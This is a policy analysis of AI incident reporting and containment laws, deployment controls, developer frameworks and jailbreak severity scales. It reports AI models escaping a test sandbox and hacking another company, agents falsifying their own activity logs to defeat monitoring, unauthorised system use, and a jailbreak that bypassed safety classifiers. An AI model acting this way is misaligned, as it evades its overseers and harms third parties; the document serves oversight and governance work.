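The initial report can be short. The state's form asks for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests, and from 2027 the emergency office will publish only anonymised annual totals. These protections may encourage companies to be frank, but they also prevent victims from using the reports to find out what happened.

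SB 53 sets no deadline for containment, but it can make a company's own deadline enforceable. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they face the same penalty for not following it. A developer whose framework promises to disable a dangerous feature within four hours therefore takes on much more legal risk than one that promises only to respond "promptly", which gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague.

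### Why SB 53 didn't reach OpenAI's July incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

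Three of the four triggers clearly don't fit. No death or bodily injury was reported, which rules out loss of control as SB 53 defines it. No one is known to have taken a frontier model's weights and caused an injury. An autonomous cyberattack is one way a catastrophic risk can arise, but nothing suggests damage of $1 billion.

The deception trigger is less clear. The law excludes tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, but only from this trigger. OpenAI's test measured how well its models could hack, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they were not told to escape their sandbox. The article also says that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, which overstates the exclusion.

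There is also evidence of deception. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. METR published this finding in late August, after Snow had testified. The hack could therefore have qualified if the agents falsified the logs to defeat OpenAI's monitoring and doing so showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The second condition is harder to meet, and SB 53 gives no test for it.

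The emergency office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make AI companies report every security breach. That is a fair description of the law, and a state office could do little with reports of every minor breach. But critics object that the law missed one of the first publicly known cases of AI models attacking another company on their own. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Because the reporting triggers are so narrow, the state can't tell from a lack of reports whether companies have had no serious incidents, have had incidents that don't qualify, or are breaking the law.

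State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours when, among other things, a model acted autonomously without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Wiener's claim is plausible because the bill required neither an injury nor deception. But OpenAI could have disputed whether the hack raised the risk of harm on the scale the bill covered.

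### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for large developers. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, her office said the 72 hours run from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. If the state applies the deadline that way, a company that spends three weeks debating whether an event qualifies could still report on time. Drug regulators avoid this problem by counting from when a company has enough information to recognise a reportable case.

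New York's shorter deadline covers the same narrow set of events as California's. Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version of the RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. The earlier version used harm thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An incident like OpenAI's would therefore raise the same doubts in New York as in California.

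In July 2026, Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Unlike those two laws, SB 315 will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to internal records might find an incident that the company failed to report, which would help reduce the uncertainty that Bauer-Kahan described.

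### How the triggers change the date of a report

Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights on 1 March 2027, and the developer notices on 3 March. On 20 April someone uses the stolen model in an attack that kills one person. The developer learns of the death and the model's role in it on 5 May. The developer has signed the EU's Code and is subject to all three regimes.

| Regime | What starts the clock | First report due |
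|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Discovery of the theft | 8 March |
| New York RAISE Act | Discovery that the theft led to a death | 8 May |
| California SB 53 | Discovery that the theft led to a death | 20 May |

The EU's AI Office would know about the theft six weeks before the attack, while both states could learn of it only afterwards. In this example, what triggers the deadline matters far more than its length. Cutting California's limit from 15 days to one would move its deadline from 20 May to 6 May, still 16 days after the death. Keeping the 15-day limit but removing the injury requirement would move the deadline to 18 March.

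The developer might also never learn of the death, or might not connect it with the stolen copy. Neither state's clock would then start.

### Federal demands and guidance

The US government has asked for faster reports than any state, but no statute backs the request. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had used government and other systems without authorisation, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI (which the administration calls "super intelligence" or SI), issued a statement on incidents. The Force told AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm, and that this process "is not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full text.

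A company's lawyers would struggle to turn this statement into a procedure, because it doesn't define an incident, give a number of hours, or specify whether "immediately" counts from the event, its discovery or the end of an investigation. The starting point matters in Anthropic's case because the company discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the task force on 9 October. The statement mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers but cites no law, and Curi and colleagues note that it leaves enforcement and penalties unclear. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

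At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a way for developers to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). This work began in mid-October, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

That same week, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published voluntary guidance with more exact definitions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the means of human oversight or its operator's limits on the task. An agent is an AI system that can act towards a goal, such as by running programs or sending messages. The incident counts whether or not it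 affects anyone outside the company.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. Suppose a company asks an agent to compare the prices of two cloud services. If the agent opens an account and spends $5,000 without permission, that may be a control incident. If it does so because an attacker hid an instruction on a web page it read, the action counts as instructed under the guidance, and the event is mainly an ordinary security problem. The company may not know which happened until it has studied the logs, so it should stop the agent without waiting to classify the event.

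A control near miss is an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but didn't become one. For example, an agent might find a way out of its test environment just before a monitor shuts it down. Hoefer reports that the guidance creates channels for telling the agencies about near misses as well as incidents.

OpenAI's July incident fits the definition of a control incident well, even without the harm to Hugging Face. Its models were told to hack within a test, and they broke through the test's limits. The federal definition has a different gap, because it covers only what agents do on their own. However many people are harmed, it excludes cases where a chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose, because the chatbot has probably not broken any limit on its task, and cases where a criminal uses a model to write a virus, because the criminal instructed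 the model.

The guidance doesn't set severity tiers either. It tells developers to set their own criteria and severity scores, and it lists severity scores as an area for future work. Two companies could therefore both follow the guidance and grade the same escape differently.

### Other countries

Few AI-specific deadlines exist outside the EU and the three US states. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that regulate AI but have no frontier developer, including the EU, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. It records which provisions on general-purpose AI are present in their laws, guidance, strategies and draft legislation, and which are missing.

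One paper found 27 operative provisions on incident reporting and 78 cases where it confirmed there was none. Only EU instruments tied a defined level of severity to a deadline. Elsewhere, reporting duties mostly come from older rules, such as those for supervised firms and online platforms. For example, a bank might have to tell its regulator that an AI system had failed, because banks already report such failures, but the company that built the model would not have to report it to anyone.

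This helps reconcile the survey with the finding by Mengesha and colleagues that almost no jurisdiction has a mandatory scheme specific to AI. Many AI incidents may be reportable under some law, but as banking failures or data breaches. Those reports go to different regulators on different deadlines, so no authority can easily see when they involve the same model.

The survey is a working paper with data up to 30 July 2026, and only 22% of the provisions in its whole dataset are in binding law. It deliberately excludes the United States and China, so its results describe how the rest of the world is responding to models built elsewhere. They don't show that the EU is the only place with graded deadlines, and in fact California has two tiers.

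### Proposals to change the triggers

OpenAI has asked California for a stronger law. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reports that the company thinks SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, links the request to the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier.

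SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The requirement doesn't cover "critical safety incident", so the routine review could leave the reporting triggers unchanged for years. Responding to criticism of the veto, Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but this is only partly true of incident reporting. Newsom released a wide set of AI policy recommendations on 18 November 2026, including what CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) calls a kill switch. These are still proposals, and a kill switch would help more with containment than with reporting.

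SB 53 does allow one change without a new statute. The emergency office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with incident-reporting standards at least as strict as California's. A developer may then choose to follow the federal standard, and if it does, breaking that standard violates SB 53. In principle, this could make voluntary federal guidance enforceable. But a developer has little reason to choose a broader federal duty over California's narrower one unless doing so saves it work, for example by replacing several state reports with one.

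Hoefer cites another proposal, from the research organisation GovAI, to extend reporting to near misses and encourage companies to report early and candidly. The main obstacle, he says, is that a candid report may record what engineers knew and when, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. A company that reported a near miss would be volunteering such evidence about an event that hurt nobody. SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests, but the attorney general, who enforces the law, may share them with other parts of government.

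*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The injury requirement for stolen weights is hard to defend by that standard, because no evidence has to be reported until someone has been hurt or killed. A better law would require a report whenever someone outside the company has probably obtained a usable copy of the weights, and would keep the injury requirement for lesser breaches. The smallest amendment, deleting the words "that results in death or bodily injury" from the first trigger, would go too far on its own, because "unauthorised access" could then include an employee who opened the wrong folder.

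## What can developers and deployers do in the first hours, and what have they promised?

The legal deadlines described so far mostly govern reports to authorities. How fast a company can stop the harm depends on the controls it built before the incident. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed five classes of control: blocking users, limiting how much anyone can use the model, restricting its features, restricting what people may use it for, and shutting it down. A developer can combine these to suit the incident. The paper noted that there was very little public work at the time on how to intervene after a model's release.

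O'Brien and colleagues give two early examples in which the company withdrew the model. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it generated made-up information. Few products depended on either model by then. O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies would be less willing to withdraw a model once many businesses had built on it. A developer that can only shut down the whole model has a strong reason to wait for more evidence, so being able to disable a single feature can let it act sooner.

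### Seven measures, from mild to strong

O'Brien and colleagues give no times for their measures. The times below are rough estimates, measured from the decision to act, for a hosted model whose developer has prepared the controls in advance.

| Measure | Time to take effect | Who bears the cost | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | Minutes | The user, who may be innocent, and any customers the user serves | Yes |
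| Limit rates of use | Minutes | Heavy users, especially businesses with automated tasks | Yes |
| Add a filter | Hours, or longer with thorough testing | People with legitimate questions on the blocked subject | Yes |
| Switch off a tool or feature | Minutes to hours | Everyone who relies on it | Yes, but agents may leave tasks half finished |
| Return to an earlier version | Hours | Customers whose products need the newer version | Yes, if the developer kept the newer version |
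| Restrict access to verified users | Minutes with a list ready, otherwise days | Everyone not yet on the list | Yes |
| Withdraw the model | Minutes to hours | All users and their customers | Yes, unless the developer destroys the model |

Developers can return a model to an earlier version. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, that it can do this worldwide and had done so after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. But an earlier version may bring back faults that the update had fixed.

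Restricting access works best if the developer already knows which customers can't safely lose the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping a list of users, such as emergency services and energy companies, who would keep access when everyone else lost it. Cutting them off too could cause deaths. Unlike withdrawing the model, destroying it can't be reversed and removes evidence, so it is rarely appropriate in the first hours.

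None of the seven measures takes back what a model has already produced. Suspending the account may be enough if a user is still working with a model on a dangerous pathogen. Once the user has circulated a finished design, containment has failed, and further restrictions can only prevent later incidents.

### Choosing between a narrow and a broad measure

The containment rule given earlier assumed that containment works completely. To compare partial measures, let *e* be the share of the harm that a measure stops. The measure is then worth its cost if

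*p* × *h* × (1 − *r*) × *e* > *c*

In the earlier example of a medical chatbot that leaks patients' records, a real leak causes $1.5 million in permanent harm per hour. Suppose the developer can either disconnect the chatbot from the records or withdraw it entirely. The costs and shares are invented.

| Measure | Cost per hour (*c*) | Share of harm stopped (*e*) | Chance of a real leak above which it pays |
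|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the records, source of the leak known | $20,000 | 95% | 1.4% |
| Disconnect the records, source unclear | $20,000 | 50% | 2.7% |
| Withdraw the chatbot | $100,000 | 100% | 6.7% |

If staff know that any leak would come from the records connection, withdrawing the chatbot is never the better choice. It costs $80,000 an hour more than disconnecting the records and prevents at most $75,000 an hour in additional harm, even if the leak is certain. If the source is unclear, withdrawal prevents up to $750,000 an hour in additional harm and is the better choice once the chance of a real leak exceeds about 11%.

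O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle measures and a high one for drastic measures. This fits the first case, but the second is an exception. When the harm is permanent and nobody understands the cause, a developer may do better to start with a broad measure and relax it as facts emerge.

### Who can stop a model, and how fast?

The times in the first table are useful only if someone is awake and allowed to act. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions at 1 a.m. About 15% of answers are wrong in the first hour, rising to 30% over the next. An automatic limit suspends most access when users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that something is interfering with customers' requests. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader follows the written plan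 and shuts the model down without further approval.

The scenario also shows how a threshold can look sensible but be too high. Only about one in ten bad answers reaches a person who can rate it, because other software uses the rest. If the 3% limit is a share of all answers, complaints reach it only when about 30% of answers are wrong.

O'Brien and colleagues also point to Toyota's production line, where any worker can pull a cord to pause the work. Sharing authority this way reduces delay but causes more unnecessary stops. *Deployment Corrections* therefore lets each company decide how to divide the authority, provided it does so in writing beforehand. A follow-up report, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), adds that the measures need preset thresholds and continuous logging.

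OpenAI has since built a much faster control for its own research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. It connects to every research job that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing. If the system goes down, it is designed to stop the models so they don't run unsupervised. Monitoring also ends a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

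The 35 seconds start with the decision, so they exclude detection and triage. If a monitor takes two days to detect a problem and staff take an hour to decide, the model has been running for 49 hours before the count begins. The figure also applies to research jobs, not to released products. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages with different safeguards. A developer can promise a quick stop much more easily in research, where stopping a job loses some computing time and an afternoon of a researcher's work, than for ChatGPT, where it would interrupt hundreds of millions of people.

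### Why nobody can recall released weights

All seven measures require the developer, or a company working with it, to control the computers that run the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machines, where the developer has no account to suspend and no feature to switch off. The developer can remove the official download and ask other sites to remove theirs, which will slow the spread of new copies, but it can't delete the copies people already have. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their proposal because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for such models.

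A tier that requires containment within an hour therefore means little for the developer of an open model. The developer must instead decide before release whether it could accept being unable to contain a danger discovered later. In the four layers of reversibility described earlier, the developer permanently loses control of a copy when someone downloads it.

After release, it still makes sense to set deadlines for the developer to warn the companies that host the model, tell the authorities what it has found, and publish a safer version. If the discovery is serious, such as expert-level help with a weapon, these warnings belong in the fastest tier, because the developer can do little else besides help others prepare their defences. The same applies to a stolen model, because the developer has no control over the thief's copy either.

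Whether a containment deadline is reasonable also depends on the kind of harm. If an open model recommends dangerous doses by mistake, most users will welcome a correction, and each company that hosts the model can add a filter to its own service, so it is reasonable to give these companies a deadline. But if the danger is deliberate misuse, fixing every hosted service may still miss the few people who intend to cause harm.

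An open model can also force another company to begin an incident response. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a leaked model helps people attack a competitor's hosted model, and the competitor has to withdraw its product until it has improved its defences. Severity tiers based only on the developer's own model would not cover this kind of incident.

### What only the deployer can do

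Suppose the hospital in the earlier example discovers that its chatbot is recommending dangerous doses. The developer can change the model, but only the hospital can take the chatbot off its patient website, send patients to a pharmacist instead, and find out which patients received the advice. The developer probably doesn't know who they are.

A manual fallback has limited capacity. If the chatbot answers 2,000 questions a day and a pharmacist can answer 100, replacing the chatbot takes 20 pharmacists. But if 5% of the questions concern doses, one pharmacist can answer those while the chatbot handles the rest. This works only if the software can reliably separate questions about doses from the others, which the hospital should test before an incident.

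The hospital still depends on the developer to explain which version of the model was running, whether other customers have seen the same fault, and whether a fix works. It also needs to know about the developer's containment measures, because a sudden return to an earlier version could break the hospital's software. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and their customers agree in advance on fallbacks, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or a human operator, and write them into their contracts. In an emergency, the developer would contact safety-critical customers first.

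They also recommend exempting emergency restrictions from uptime guarantees. Otherwise, a developer might hurry a dangerous model back into service to avoid paying compensation. The exemption moves some of the cost to the deployer, so a hospital using the model would have good reason to ask for prompt notice in return.

A third company may stand between the two. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls a company that hosts and runs models an "inference provider", and proposes that governments require these companies, like developers and deployers, to secure the systems they control. The hospital then has another emergency contact, and its staff need to know in advance what each company can switch off.

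The evidence is also spread across these companies. Sidhu and colleagues list the records investigators need, including what users asked, what actions an agent took, any changes to its task or permissions, and internal records such as who approved a change to the system. A deployer may not be able to see everything a user supplied to the model, so it can't assume its own logs are complete. The hospital should immediately ask the developer to preserve its records, before routine deletion removes them. Conversations with patients are sensitive, so the hospital also has to limit who can read what it saves.

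Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, proposes a schedule that begins with this evidence:

| Hours since the incident | Main task |
|---|---|
| 0–6 | Secure the logs, record the model version, save the full exchange and pause access where possible |
| 6–24 | Let an independent evaluator check the developer's account |
| 24–48 | Have officials decide on wider measures, using experts' advice |
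| 48–72 | Tell the public what has happened so far and when to expect more |

The first two steps are there because the developer has the best access to the evidence but also has commercial reasons to settle on a convenient explanation. Xiyue presents the schedule as an early-stage proposal, and its main weakness is that it treats every incident alike. A patient who has just received dangerous advice can't wait until the third day for a warning. Saving evidence shouldn't delay containment either, and it won't if the system saves logs automatically.

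### What the largest developers have published

Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that about half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents. Their findings for six of the largest developers follow.

| Developer | Incident response process | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Explicit | A Responsible Scaling Officer answers for interim safeguards if a model passes a capability threshold |
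| Microsoft | Explicit | The plan provides for crisis managers, forensic investigators and communications managers |
| OpenAI | Unclear or lacking detail | Monitoring aims to stop or catch users who misuse models |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear or lacking detail | Possible safeguards include moderating accounts and verifying users |
| xAI | Unclear or lacking detail | Internal tools raise an alert when a measurement crosses a threshold |
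| Meta | No mention | The framework concentrates on assessing risks before release |

The review covers public documents, so a company may have better plans than its rating suggests. It also doesn't compare time targets, so it can't show whether a company lacks them. The named officer at Anthropic is less relevant to incident response than the title suggests, because the role as described concerns the results of capability tests. Handling an incident at 3 a.m. requires someone on duty with the authority to switch something off.

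In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute searched Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI for a framework for reporting serious incidents and found none. This is consistent with the favourable rating for Anthropic, since a company can have a process for handling incidents without one for reporting them. The search took place before California's SB 53 came into force.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave the most specific answers in the institute's survey. It said it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. It also reported a live emergency drill, a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies. OpenAI's quoted answer describes response leads, on-call rotas and thresholds for escalation, but gives no number of hours and mentions no drill. Both answers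 are self-reported, but an outsider could check Z.ai's 12-hour figure against a future incident, which isn't possible with OpenAI's stated goal of a "rapid, coordinated" response.

OpenAI has since described an AI Safety Incident Response Plan in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its safety framework under California's SB 53. Staff first decide whether an event is an AI safety incident, then assess its severity and notify the right teams. Response teams contain the incident and look for its cause, and the company assesses whether it must report it. The framework doesn't list the severity levels, name the person in charge or set a time target for containing an incident. In it, OpenAI promises only to report to authorities "within the required deadlines".

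The framework's tiers measure what a model can do, such as how much it could help a novice make a biological weapon. A model in the lowest tier could still give someone fatal medical advice, so these tiers can't serve as severity levels for incidents.

OpenAI has set numerical targets for publicly disclosing cases in which its models behave in unexpected or concerning ways. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced the voluntary disclosure process in September 2026. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a case and that reviewers then assign it to one of three tracks.

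| Track | Time to public disclosure |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Longer, with no stated limit |

Fried and Sabin don't say whether the count starts when an employee flags the case or when reviewers assign it to a track. If an employee flagged a case on 1 March 2027 and reviewers found it ready for disclosure on 15 March, the deadline would be 9 March on the first reading and 23 March on the second.

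The tracks also depend on how much investigation a case needs, which isn't the same as its severity. The slowest track generally covers complex cases that involve third parties. An attack on another company would probably belong there, while OpenAI could publish a harmless case of a model hiding a mistake within six business days. The company may issue a first notice before it finishes investigating, which would shorten the wait, but Fried and Sabin report no deadline for that notice. Legal and security obligations can delay the details further. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can take it to senior leadership.

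The framework that OpenAI uses to comply with SB 53 includes neither the 35-second stop nor the disclosure targets, so missing either would probably not, by itself, expose the company to the law's penalties.

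## How should a reported jailbreak be graded, fixed and disclosed?

A reported jailbreak usually triggers no legal deadline, because it hasn't hurt anyone yet. The developer decides how serious the report is and how quickly to respond. In June 2026 the US government rejected one such decision by Anthropic, which then had to withdraw its two newest models for almost three weeks. Companies and researchers have since proposed several ways to grade jailbreaks and handle reports of them.

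### The Claude Fable 5 episode

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners, because the model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past the safeguards.

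| Date (US Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon, which has already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, tells the government |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to act, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
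| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations have Mythos 5 back |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Most of these dates come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The times of the 90-minute demand and the shutdown come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about another matter. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day.

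The order required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the order's legal basis. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off less than five hours after the order arrived. If it had already kept a list of verified users, it might have been able to use the narrower measure described in the previous section and keep some of them online.

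The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. On 12 June Anthropic said that the technique had identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

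Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the administration's claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking abilities, and that Anthropic dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

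Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, later testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed there had been no review by other departments.

Anthropic's account is easier to check because Anthropic named the models it compared. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. But Anthropic had chosen the tests and given Moussouris the report. Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is also generous, since its own list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block includes developing exploits. The officials quoted in these accounts gave no technical evidence for their view.

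The two sides disagree about *e*, which in the previous section's containment rule is the share of the harm that a measure stops. Withdrawing Fable 5 would stop almost none of the harm if attackers could get the same help from half a dozen other models, but nearly all of it if the technique opened up abilities that only Mythos 5 had. The two sides could therefore have reached opposite decisions even if they agreed on how bad a cyberattack would be.

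Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is harder to tell what changed the government's mind. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the reason was unclear at the time.

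### Anthropic's draft severity scale

After the episode, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which grades a jailbreak on four axes. Anthropic is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
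| Breadth | On how many targets or tasks does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

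The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

Graders may then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, the jailbreak can't be fixed soon, or it becomes much worse when combined with another known flaw.

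On this scale, as in CVSS, one low score can offset a high one. The developer can partly correct this weakness by raising the level. For example, a technique that gives expert hackers a serious new ability scores zero for discoverability if a trusted researcher keeps it secret. The zero lowers the sum, but the developer can raise the level in case the technique leaks.

The rule can also overstate severity. A technique may be well known, easy to use and broad but add only slightly to what free tools can do. Its three high scores then raise the level, and nobody may use their judgement to lower it. That is a reasonable tradeoff to stop a developer from understating its own problem. But the developer still chooses the score for capability gain, and the difference between zero and one on that axis can decide whether the report counts at all.

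Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with three examples involving Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two of them, someone uses a jailbreak to make a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could. In the third, someone does the same with a present-day model. The model produces essentially the same output in all three examples, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain in the third is zero and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0.

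Grading a jailbreak by how much help it adds beyond other available tools makes sense for a developer deciding whether to withdraw a model, because withdrawal does little good if the same help is available elsewhere. It works less well as a rule for a whole industry. If a competitor's poorly protected model counts as an available tool, it lowers the severity of everyone else's jailbreaks, and each developer could point to the others as a reason not to hurry. The severity level can also fall while a report waits in a queue, so any deadline should depend on the level at the time of the report.

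The scale would not have settled the Fable 5 dispute, because the Amazon technique would probably have scored zero for capability gain by Anthropic's tests but would have scored high by the government's account. Both sides would have known, though, to start by giving the same task to other models and comparing the results. Anthropic published its detailed comparison 18 days after the order.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article for security professionals, also criticizes the scale for leaving out what the jailbroken model is connected to. The same technique is far more dangerous against an agent that can change a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot. Its second objection is that the companies whose models are graded control the scale. The article suggests merging the scale with the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a broader project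 at the nonprofit OWASP. Its author is a founding member of that project, but the companies do have the conflict of interest he describes.

The scale covers only cybersecurity and has no axis for reversibility. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares this system to CVSS and lists its criteria as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which resemble three of the four CJS axes.

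### The CNAS axes, and the missing deadlines

While Fable 5 was still offline, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a different set of axes in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). The paper is addressed to the US government and covers every kind of dangerous request, including those about biological and chemical weapons.

| What the axis measures | CJS | CNAS |
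|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the new ability is | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| How many people can obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work an attack still takes | Ease of weaponisation | Partly under diffusion |
| Whether it works in long conversations and agent tasks | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer may fail when an attacker needs the model to work through a long task, such as breaking into a network step by step. CNAS also considers whether the unlocked ability was already available, so graders using its axes would have faced the same question about Fable 5. Unlike Anthropic, CNAS gives no formula for combining the axes. This avoids false precision, but two officials could follow the proposal and still grade the same jailbreak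 differently.

Neither proposal sets deadlines for its levels. CNAS recommends a "stronger, swifter response" to higher risks, with options ranging from a patch to cutting off public access. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures immediately "upon confirmation of severity", but only for the most severe class. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

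Anthropic's promise has two gaps. First, the clock starts when triage ends, and nothing limits how long triage may take. Second, the promise doesn't make clear whether a universal jailbreak that nobody has used yet belongs in the most severe class. Anthropic's example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. For software flaws, by contrast, Anthropic has published deadlines of 30 and 45 days for other people's fixes.

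### Where can a finder report a jailbreak?

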